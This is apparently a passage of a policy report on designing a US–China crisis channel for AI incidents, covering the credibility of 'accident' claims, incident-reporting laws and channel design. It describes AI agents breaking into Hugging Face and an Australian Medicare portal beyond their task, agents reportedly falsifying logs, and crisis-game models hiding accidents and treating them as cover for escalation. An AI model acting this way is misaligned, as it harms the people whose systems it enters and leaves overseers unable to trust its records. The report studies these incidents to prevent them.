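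But a government that attacked on purpose also wants to avoid retaliation, so it has the same reason to say "accident" as an innocent one. The claim is still some evidence of innocence, because a government that says its agent broke in by mistake can no longer deny involvement. Many attackers would rather deny everything, and some want the victim to know who did it. An attacker should therefore claim an accident less often than an innocent government would, though perhaps not much less.

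### A worked example

In the imagined break-in at a Chinese power company, the trail leads to the United States. The numbers here are invented. Before any message arrives, Beijing thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the intrusion was deliberate, and it will retaliate if that probability is above 0.25. This threshold means Beijing considers an unanswered attack three times as bad as retaliation over an accident.

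If the intrusion really was an accident, Washington says so 90 per cent of the time. It sometimes stays silent because it doesn't know or because it fears blame. If the intrusion was an attack, Washington claims an accident 60 per cent of the time. After hearing the claim, Beijing should put the probability of an attack at

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.78 ≈ 0.31

This probability is lower than before but still above 0.25, so Beijing retaliates. If the claim comes with logs (records of what the agent did), and an attacker could supply convincing ones only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.04 / 0.58, or about 0.07, and Beijing holds back.

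| What Beijing receives | How often after an accident | How often after an attack | Probability of an attack | Does Beijing retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 10% | 40% | 0.73 | Yes |
| The word "accident" | 90% | 60% | 0.31 | Yes |
| The word "accident", with logs | 90% | 10% | 0.07 | No |

The result depends on how many times more likely an innocent government is to send the message than a guilty one. This ratio must be at least 2 to lower Beijing's suspicion to its threshold. It is only 1.5 for the bare claim, but 9 for the claim with logs.

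Whether a warning helps also depends on what Beijing believed beforehand. Had Beijing started with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the bare claim would have lowered it to 0.22 and prevented retaliation. Quarrels in calmer periods therefore affect whether a warning works later. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American AI models, probably with Beijing's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing called the charge groundless. An American official who believed the accusation would probably start with a higher probability after the next suspicious intrusion from China.

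Fear of war has the opposite effect. If Beijing thought a mistaken retaliation could lead to a serious war, it might set its threshold at 0.35, and the claim alone would be enough to prevent retaliation. In this example, a warning that cannot be checked can therefore work, but only if Beijing is less suspicious at the start or more afraid of a mistake.

### What could come with a warning

A government can make its claim more believable by doing something that would hurt a liar more than an honest sender. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that the public at home will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they pay in advance, such as by mobilising troops.

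Fearon was writing about how leaders communicate their interests, including through threats, but the idea can be adapted to reassurance. An American president who said on television that an incident was an accident would suffer serious political damage if a leak later showed that he had ordered it as an attack. Switching off a valuable AI model for a month would be a sunk cost, which is less convincing because an attacker could accept the same loss and might think the attack was worth it.

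A public warning can be harder to accept, though. Trager cites research by Kurizaki showing that states make some threats in private to avoid arousing the public in the country they are threatening. Beijing could similarly accept a private warning without facing a public demand for revenge. But a private warning commits the sender less, so governments may have to give up some credibility to make a warning easier to accept.

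Reputation could make private messages somewhat more credible. Trager also cites Sartori's argument that a state's need to keep its reputation in bargaining makes its threats more credible. If the same holds for warnings, a government that expects to use the AI channel often would have a reason not to lie on it. If the channel carries only one message every few years, governments have little reputation to protect on it.

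The other approach is to send evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses, so the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Most of the evidence a government could attach to an AI warning falls in between because it is difficult but not impossible to fake.

| Evidence | What it could help to show | What it may give away | How it could mislead |
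|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the agent's instructions and actions | Whether anyone ordered the intrusion | How the developer builds and monitors its agents | People, or the agents themselves, can alter the records |
| Identifiers, such as the model's name and the accounts and internet addresses it used | Which activity in the victim's network came from the agent | Accounts and servers that the sender uses for other work | The sender may leave some out, or name a decoy |
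| Proof of shutdown | That this system will do no more harm | Where and how the system runs | Copies may still be running elsewhere |
| Help with containment, such as a list of the machines entered and passwords taken | That the sender is giving up its access | How much the sender knows about the victim's weaknesses | The list may be incomplete, and a "repair" may be a new way in |

Beijing could check part of the logs, because the power company's servers would have recorded the same connections. But a match would show only that Washington had the agent's real records, which it would also have if it had attacked deliberately. An accident differs from an attack in the instructions the agent received, and those are the hardest part for Beijing to check because only the American side has records of them.

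An honest government could also unknowingly pass on false logs if its AI agents had altered them, as those at Hugging Face reportedly did. As a partial remedy, a developer could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs with an outside body as it records them. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone later changes it. A government that wanted to fake an accident would then have to prepare the false record before or during the attack.

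Help with containment is probably the best evidence of good faith. An attacker that hands over a full list of the machines it controls loses much of what it wanted from the attack, but an innocent government never wanted that access. Beijing would have good reason to accept the list but refuse any software or engineers offered with it.

All of this assumes Washington has something to send. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in the two countries do not currently provide the information such a channel would need.

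### Warning before discovery

A warning can also be more credible if it comes early. Once Beijing has found the intrusion and complained, calling it an accident is an obvious excuse. If Washington reports the intrusion first, it has no complaint to answer yet, and a deliberate attacker would expose its own operation by giving the same warning.

Suppose Washington warns Beijing before Beijing discovers the intrusion in 30 per cent of accidents, but in only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks. If Beijing is warned and then finds the intrusion, the probability that it was deliberate is 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1. This is well below the threshold, even though Washington has sent no logs.

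An attacker might still give an early warning after copying everything it wanted, or to draw attention away from a second intrusion. The larger problem is that early warnings may be rare. The victim can notice first, as Hugging Face did, and a government that notices first may hope that the victim never will. A government is therefore most tempted to keep quiet when its warning would be most believable, before the victim notices. The Soviet Union after Chernobyl and India after its missile launch both waited until the news was out.

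### How a warning could do harm

Deception is the most obvious danger. In a hundred crises like the one in the example, 60 would be accidents and 40 would be attacks. Without any message, Beijing would retaliate in all of them. If it accepts claims that come with logs, it holds back in 54 of the accidents and 4 of the attacks. Beijing considers an unanswered attack three times as bad as a mistaken retaliation, so the 4 unanswered attacks are as bad as 12 mistaken retaliations, far fewer than the 54 it avoids.

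But if logs became the accepted proof of innocence, intelligence services would start preparing false ones in advance. In the example, logs no longer bring the probability below Beijing's threshold once attackers can produce convincing fakes 45 per cent of the time. Beijing can limit the damage by keeping its defences separate from its decision about retaliation. Even if it believes the message, it should block the agent, change its passwords and look for other intruders.

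An honest sender can also give a false reassurance. In the imagined power company break-in, an honest American denial on 17 July would have been wrong, and Beijing would have trusted Washington's next message less. Officials can reduce this risk by reporting only what they have checked and saying plainly what they don't know, though this is hard when a president wants to calm the other side quickly.

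Security agencies may object that a warning reveals too much to a rival. It discloses that a developer has lost control of a model, perhaps before anyone has fixed the vulnerability it used to escape, and the victim's reply discloses what the victim can detect. For commercial systems, the additional harm from disclosure may often be small, since OpenAI and Hugging Face published a good deal about the July break-in themselves. It would be much larger for a military or intelligence system.

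False alarms could do harm in two ways. Officials who receive many trivial notices may stop reading them carefully, and a single alarming but mistaken notice could lead Beijing to disconnect part of its power grid unnecessarily. The heavy traffic through the nuclear risk reduction centres is only partly reassuring, because a first report about a runaway agent would be far less certain than a routine notice.

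The last worry is that an easy apology will encourage carelessness. This worry has some merit with AI, because a government has to apologise for harm that a company caused. A developer might take more risks if it expected Washington to repair relations afterwards. Domestic penalties could discourage that, whether or not a channel exists.

Between governments, though, apologies have seldom been easy, as the aircraft collision of 2001 showed. Other governments would also be much more suspicious of one that reported its third accident in a year. So far, governments seem more likely to stay silent for fear of what an admission would bring than to become reckless because they can easily excuse an accident.

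### What crisis games have tested

Games between AI models offer some evidence about whether players would admit an accident. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. Every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement.

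Payne also built accidents into the game. When a player chose a nuclear threat or anything more aggressive, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps further up the scale. Only that player learned that this was an accident, and it could say so in its public statement.

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No player told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, even though the game prompted players to consider it. Their opponents treated the accidents as aggression. Some players tried to benefit from the confusion, and one reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. In two games, an accident turned a more limited choice into all-out nuclear war.

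This is weak evidence about governments. Newer models have replaced the three that played, and in most scenarios they were warned that losing or backing down would be disastrous. Payne cites an earlier study in which AI models were significantly more aggressive than human security experts in a US–China crisis. No player admitted an accident, so the games cannot show whether an opponent would have believed such an admission. An opponent would have had good reason to doubt it, because the models did what they had announced only about 70 per cent of the time.

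Human players have hidden an AI incident too. The Davis Center's *Race Against AI Inside Red Horizon* describes a 2018 crisis exercise with American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams. The American team faced an incident involving an AI called Skynet, and some people in the room realised how close they had come to starting a nuclear war. They didn't tell the other teams until the final debriefing. The other teams thought they had spent the afternoon in lively negotiations. One session is weak evidence, but it agrees with Payne's result, and the teams had ample opportunity to talk to each other.

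Other exercises have focused on how governments decide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a workshop in Washington where participants played American agencies and foreign governments, including China's. The scenario involved a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, ambiguous intelligence, and signs of foreign interference. Participants struggled to verify the intelligence and to agree on a proportionate response, but the published summary doesn't report how they treated messages from other governments.

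The research organisation RAND runs exercises that simulate a meeting of the president's senior security officials during an AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In each session, all the players represent a single government, so the exercises cannot test whether a rival would believe what that government says.

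A better test could run crisis games as a randomised trial, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, did in 2023. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* found that uncertainty about a rival's AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise calls for war games that control their variables and are run enough times to produce statistically meaningful results.

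Researchers could apply this to a crisis channel by giving many pairs of teams the same intrusion and secretly telling half of the source teams that they had ordered it. They could let some source teams send only words and let others attach real or forged logs. They could then count how often the guilty teams claimed an accident and how often the victims believed them. These counts would begin to replace the invented percentages in the worked example.

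## Would a government learn of an incident in time to warn anyone?

A government usually has to learn what an AI system has done from the company that runs it, and the company may not know either. In Australia in 2026, OpenAI took almost two months to notice that its agent had broken into a government website, and another four weeks to tell anyone there. Teams in a crisis game don't face this delay because the organisers tell them what their own side has done.

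### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, according to a company statement relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It then found a way into the non-public part of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records.

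In November, the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the sequence of events from those documents. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the date the agency alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity service.

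| Date in Australia | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email | Almost 36 hours |
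| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and alert the Signals Directorate | 4 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 4 days |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the email, from 18 June to 10 September. But it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so the gap was 83 days in either country's local time. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirms that the access happened in June and concedes that it should have handled its response better.

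The first and longest delay occurred because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted the company to search what Information Age describes as billions of past test and training runs.

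By contrast, OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face break-in of 11 to 13 July to its own agents by 20 July. Its staff probably had less reason to watch the Medicare agent closely, since that agent was looking up public statistics rather than taking a hacking test. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare agent and alerted staff for urgent review, which is plausible, but only OpenAI can check it.

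OpenAI may discover more incidents months after they happened. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI was reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025.

OpenAI chose the second delay. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has said it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. That is a reasonable concern, since a hasty report may be wrong. But the email OpenAI sent said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys), while the company's statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. After four weeks of checking, the first report was still wrong about something the agency badly needed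 to know. Kwon drew the sensible conclusion, telling the inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

Contact between senior leaders did not help. Bot Mutiny, citing *The Guardian*, reports that Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the matter. Altman may not have known about it.

OpenAI had sent its email to a public address for reporting security problems, which Services Australia checked once a day. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived. The two parties were friendly, and as far as is publicly known, the US government played no part in the warning.

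### What the law makes companies report

OpenAI could take its time because no Australian law set a deadline. The Saudi newspaper *Okaz* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at Australian hearings in October that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. Some other places have reporting rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has included a reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. China has had national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents since November 2025.

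| Rules | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | May it go to a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | The law doesn't provide for it, but the state may pass reports to the federal government |
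| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same events | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Apparently not provided for |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, if it goes to a regulator with which there is a confidentiality arrangement |
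| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Operators of networks in China | Disruption, leaked data or financial loss above set levels | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | The regulator for the sector and the police, or the provincial cyberspace office | No public provision |

All the deadlines in the American laws and the European code start when the company finds out, or later, so none would have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare case. If they had applied from 12 August, New York would have had a report by 15 August, the EU by 17 August and California by 27 August, still two weeks before OpenAI's email.

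But the Medicare breach would probably not have triggered the American rules. Nobody died or was injured, and California defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars in damage. The only other clause that might apply covers deceiving the developer, and nothing published suggests that the Medicare agent did that. The clause fits the Hugging Face agents better because they reportedly falsified logs, though OpenAI could have argued that their conduct did not make a catastrophe more likely.

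The European code is closer to what a victim would want because it names cyberattacks explicitly. But the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was for internal use only. A lawyer could argue either way about whether those duties covered it. California's law does cover models that a developer uses only internally, which matters because both of OpenAI's 2026 break-ins involved unreleased models.

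China's rules require by far the fastest reporting, and an operator that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. But the duty falls on whoever runs the affected network. If an American agent disrupted a Chinese power company badly enough, the company would have to tell the authorities within an hour, and Beijing could ask Washington about it the same day. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American power company, the developer would have no clear duty under these rules to report it, because the damaged network isn't its own. Beijing is therefore more likely to learn through these rules that China is the victim than that a Chinese company is the source. The American state laws are more useful for learning that an American company is the source than that the United States is the victim, but they are much slower and apply only to very serious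 harm.

Australia is now planning to require AI companies to report incidents involving their own models. On 10 November, Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, including of misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the developer intended).

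That wording would cover the Medicare breach, which the American definitions would probably miss. Albanese called its direct implications minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but he wants a regulator that can punish companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not said how many hours or days "rapidly" means.

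### From a company to Beijing

Suppose an OpenAI engineer finds in an old log that an agent entered a Chinese power company's network a month ago. The report would have to pass through several offices before anyone in Beijing read it.

1. The company investigates. Its engineers want to be sure, and its lawyers ask whether a report would amount to admitting a crime. Its executives may be thinking of customers, lawsuits and investors. OpenAI took at least 29 days over this with Australia.
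2. If the incident meets California's definition, the report goes to an office in Sacramento that mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes. The office may send it on to the federal government, but does not have to. It must first give serious thought to the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.
3. Federal agencies examine it. The FBI may want silence while it looks into a possible crime. If the agent found an unknown flaw in the power company's software, an intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it. Once an agency has classified the report, officials need approval to share it with a foreign government, and China would be among the hardest recipients to approve. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority also commits a crime.
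4. Somebody takes it to the people who run the channel. Bessent's Treasury has no obvious role in any of the earlier steps, so another department would have to think of calling him.
5. Beijing passes the message down. If it arrives at the foreign ministry or the vice premier's office, officials there have to find the right regulator, and the regulator has to find the engineers. In Australia a notice took nine days to travel the other way, from a public inbox to the prime minister's office.

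Nobody has published timings for the middle steps, because no such report is known to have gone through the whole process. Those steps could take an afternoon if the president's staff took an interest. A report could also stop permanently at the second or third step without anyone breaking the law, and Beijing would never know it existed.

A Chinese developer would face tighter secrecy rules. Since September 2021, China has required technology companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The same rules forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. Chinese engineers could break the law by telling an American hospital how their agent had got into its systems.

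Chinese companies risk penalties if they don't report promptly to the government. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, software that much of the internet uses, and told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Alibaba had followed what security researchers regard as good practice, and the suspension gave its competitors reason to tell the government first.

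A company could bypass this route by writing directly to the victim, as OpenAI did in September. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately. This is probably the fastest way to limit the damage, but if the victim is in a rival country, it could make Washington look worse. The Chinese power company would tell its regulator within the hour, and Beijing might ask the White House about an American break-in before the White House had heard of it. To prevent this, the AI company would need to tell its own government at the same time as the victim, but no federal law specifically requires that for AI incidents.

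### Reporting laws first, or the line first?

Paul Triolo told VOA that domestic reporting rules have to come first. That order makes sense for a duty to notify. A government that promises to report within a day, but hears from its companies after a month, will break its promise without meaning to, and the other government would find it hard to tell this apart from concealment. The Medicare case supports him rather strongly, since OpenAI was free to report as it liked and took at least four weeks to do so after it learned of the incident.

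Other experts would start with less, such as Kyle Chan's "selective sharing". The nuclear hotline is a precedent, since it opened eight years before Washington and Moscow agreed on a duty to report accidents. A reporting law covering the whole United States could take years to pass, and it would be better to have a line in the meantime.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different incidents. When the victim notices the incident, a voluntary line is useful even without a reporting law. Beijing can ask about an intrusion, and American officials can call the few companies whose agents might be responsible. In July, such a question could have prompted OpenAI to check its logs a few days earlier. When the victim notices nothing, the warning has to start with the company, which will give one only out of goodwill or because it has a duty to report.

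If a reporting law sets heavy penalties and a deadline that runs from discovery, a company can avoid having to report by not looking through its old logs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that nobody had ordered. Australia seems to have considered this problem. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, but this only rewards them for reporting what they already know. To shorten the 54 days, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, including those researching skin medicines.

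## What are the design options for an AI channel?

Suppose a developer's monitoring catches one of its agents inside a foreign hospital's network. The discovery helps the hospital only if someone in the developer's government knows whom to call abroad and what to tell them. As of the end of November 2026, the US and Chinese governments had published nothing about whom to call or what to say. NDTV reports that in Shenzhen they had promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which would be a natural place to settle both.

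*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 workshop report by Sarah Shoker and colleagues, included crisis hotlines among its six measures. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggested an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" that would copy the nuclear accidents agreement of 1971. Ruhl wanted the hotline to cover civilian as well as military systems, which looks wise after the break-ins of 2026.

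### Who answers the call

| At each end | What they could do quickly | What they would find hard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Stop a retaliation and commit the whole government | They know nothing until somebody briefs them, and aides hesitate to wake them over a doubtful case |
| National security staff | Bring several ministries together | They are few, and they often leave with the leader who appointed them |
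| Armed forces | Hold units back and explain a stray ship or drone | They have little say over a private company, and Beijing has cut military contacts in anger before |
| AI institutes | Read logs and question developers as fellow engineers | They cannot speak for the police, the spies or the army |
| A staffed centre | Answer at any hour and find the right office | It depends on other people for decisions |

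The published proposals mostly combine several of these options. Godek and Elmgren want a coordinating group under appointed representatives, with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. They would route military AI incidents in the physical world through existing defence channels, such as the telephone link between the two defence ministries. That works for a stray drone but less well for an AI agent in a hospital's computers, because at first nobody can tell whether the agent belongs to a company or an army. Whoever takes the first call therefore needs permission to pass it between civilian and military officials.

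Paul Triolo's suggestion to put technical staff in existing AI safety institutions has a political problem. The obvious American choice is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the restrictions on chip exports, so Chinese engineers might be reluctant to share information with it. China's nearest equivalent is a loose association of research bodies formed in 2025, and neither it nor the American center could order a company to shut down a system.

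Both governments are also short of specialists. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* argues that they should bring in outside experts while they recruit their own, and The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the reasons to doubt the alert system. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wrote in *Arab News* that "there is no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". These positions are compatible because a government can have outside engineers explain what an agent did and still need an official to promise that the state did not order it.

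Ruhl leaves open whether the channel should be a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI on existing ones. Using existing lines would be quicker, but a call on the presidents' line or the defence link is alarming in itself, which is a drawback when the matter may turn out to be a software fault.

The best arrangement is probably a staffed centre in each capital, with an agreed route to the leaders for the most serious cases, such as those involving nuclear command systems. The American nuclear centre shows that one can run for decades. But a centre would do little good if the duty officer in Beijing needed permission to use the telephone, so the two governments should write down which messages a duty officer may send without permission.

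### What sets off a message

A government could promise to report events on a fixed list, events above a severity threshold, or whatever events it chooses. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, describes another option from the September 2026 proposal, which is to report any action by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack.

These rules cover different incidents. For example, the list might include any AI agent that enters a foreign hospital, bank, power company or government network without permission, while the severity rule might require a death or the loss of an essential service to 10,000 people for an hour.

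| Event | On the list? | Severe enough? | Could look like an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a foreign AI company, as at Hugging Face | No | No | Yes |
| An agent copies files from a government health portal | Yes | No | Possibly |
| An agent blocks patient records at several hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent sits unnoticed in a power company's network | Yes | No | Yes |
| A military drone loses contact and heads for a foreign ship | No | No | Yes |

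The severity rule works worst, because it triggers a warning only after the damage that the warning might have prevented. The rule in the last column covers nearly everything, but officials applying it have to guess how a rival would see an event, and an embarrassed official can easily persuade himself that nobody would worry. A list leaves the least room for such self-persuasion. *Information sharing incident reporting and incident response frontier AI risks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise advises institutions to define incident reporting precisely.

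Ruhl warns that measures tied to current AI capabilities may stay relevant for only a few months. A list of victims, such as hospitals, would therefore be better than a list of model types, because it would still be relevant when today's agents are obsolete.

Kyle Chan would begin by letting each side choose what to share. According to China Daily, his "selective sharing" could include discussion of incidents that are already public. For example, the two teams could each say whether they would have sent a message about the Hugging Face break-in, and when. This would show how far apart their definitions are without revealing secrets. Later, each side could be required to report listed events and remain free to send anything else. A victim should be able to ask a question without meeting any severity threshold, since it may be asking because it cannot tell how serious the event is.

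### Text or voice

Written messages suit technical facts, because a hurried interpreter can easily get one digit of an internet address wrong and send engineers to the wrong machine. Speech is better for clearing up a misunderstanding once both sides have the facts.

AI has weakened the case for speech, however, because software can now imitate a minister's voice from a short recording. Murphy's *Lost Signals* (2026) examines how new technologies threaten nuclear crisis communications and whether leaders can still trust the hotlines. Officials can protect a text with a digital signature, a code that only the real sender's key can produce. They could then speak by telephone, using a number the two sides had already exchanged.

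Text brings a newer hazard, because an AI program that staff use to translate or summarise an agent's logs may follow instructions hidden in them. A person should therefore read the original wording of anything important, and the computer that opens the other side's attachments should not be connected to any other system.

The channel also has to keep working during the incident. Murphy's employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict or its escalation. That would be valuable if runaway agents were disrupting ordinary networks. For most incidents, encrypted email and a telephone would be enough, and Washington and Beijing could have those working in weeks.

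### Speed, and whether anyone owes a reply

The rules for the US–China defence telephone link allow 24 hours to accept or decline a proposed call in writing. The Frontier Model Forum separates incident reporting from incident response, which it describes as a real-time, two-way exchange between a company's teams and the affected parties. A crisis channel falls under response, so its deadlines should be in minutes and hours. Thirty minutes to acknowledge a message and four hours to give a first answer would be reasonable starting points, though only practice would show whether the two bureaucracies could meet them.

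A government gives up little by promising to acknowledge messages, since under the UN expert group's 2021 wording an acknowledgement accepts none of the sender's claims. But if governments also promised to answer the question "Was it yours?", one with a secret operation to protect would have to break the promise or lie, and it would probably lie. The two sides would do better to promise to acknowledge and look into every message, while remaining free to reply that they have nothing to say.

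If acknowledgements normally arrived within half an hour, the sender could infer something from silence. That is mostly a benefit, but the sender could also mistake a broken server for a sign of guilt. The sender should have to try a second route before it concludes anything from silence.

Ruhl notes that Beijing has ignored crisis lines before, including after the balloon incident, and sees this as a reason to work harder at making their use a habit. He may be right, although no response deadline would have made Wei Fenghe take a call his government wanted to refuse. An acknowledgement from a duty officer at least lets an angry government stay in contact without agreeing to talk.

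### Keeping confidences

Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's work on national security strategy, urged caution about AI talks with China at a conference on 2 November. She advised negotiators to watch closely what they can hope to learn in exchange for what they disclose, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is good advice for the channel as a whole, but it is hard to apply to each message because the government at the source of an accident usually has more to tell than the victim. A common form would help, since each side would owe the same kinds of facts when it was the source.

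Senders will also worry that prosecutors could use a message as evidence against the company, or that a president could read it out at a rally. Civil aviation offers a precedent for handling the first problem. Under international rules, accident investigators work to prevent future crashes and leave blame and liability to others. Washington and Beijing could similarly agree not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions or prosecution, while staying free to act on evidence they gathered independently.

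Hospitals need the technical details to defend themselves, so complete secrecy would defeat the purpose. The sender could mark those details for wide distribution and keep the explanation of who was responsible between the two centres. It could also leave the company's name for a later message, unless the victim needed it to stop the harm.

### Practice

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) emphasises routine contact. A weekly test message would detect broken equipment, and an unannounced test at three in the morning would show whether staff were awake to respond. The most useful test would measure how long each centre took to reach an engineer at a leading AI company who could stop an agent.

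Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue with four functions: shared definitions, routine exchange of information, notification procedures and review after an incident. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings discussion in October that the November talks could usefully produce a regular dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving, cross-border incidents. China Daily reports that Chan thought both were feasible. Regular tests also have a political use, because if one side stopped taking part, the other would learn that the line was closed before needing to use it.

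### Two countries or more

A line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia in 2026. Ruhl describes a harder case, in which China learns that a laboratory in a third country has trained an AI that is gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Beijing could call Washington, and the two might have only minutes to act. But neither could simply order the laboratory to shut the system down, and the government with the authority to do so would not be on the call.

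| Members | What it adds | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | The two leading AI powers, with only one relationship to manage | Victims and developers elsewhere hear nothing |
| Those two and Russia | Another major nuclear and cyber power, whose president has already promised the other two talks on nuclear risks | The war in Ukraine, and Moscow's record of denying cyber operations |
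| Those two, Britain and the EU | Experienced testers in London, and a regulator in Brussels that can demand reports from companies | Beijing would face several American partners at once, and the EU would have to decide which of its 27 governments saw each message |
| All UN members | Almost every possible victim | A message to everyone is practically public |

Adding governments to a channel makes a leak more likely. If each government that receives a secret message has a 5 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the risk of a leak is 5 per cent with one recipient, about 19 per cent with four (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 37 per cent with nine. A sender that expects a leak will remove whatever could embarrass it or help a rival, so each new member hears about more incidents but learns less about each one. Governments would not all be equally likely to leak, and senders would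 probably share only what they would tell the member they trust least.

Existing groups have avoided the problem partly by choosing their members. The network of government AI institutes that began work in 2024 had ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China. Forums that handle no secrets can be more open. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a gathering on several jurisdictions' policies, with a closed session on building a shared understanding of unacceptable AI risks. A similar meeting could settle definitions for governments to use on their own crisis lines.

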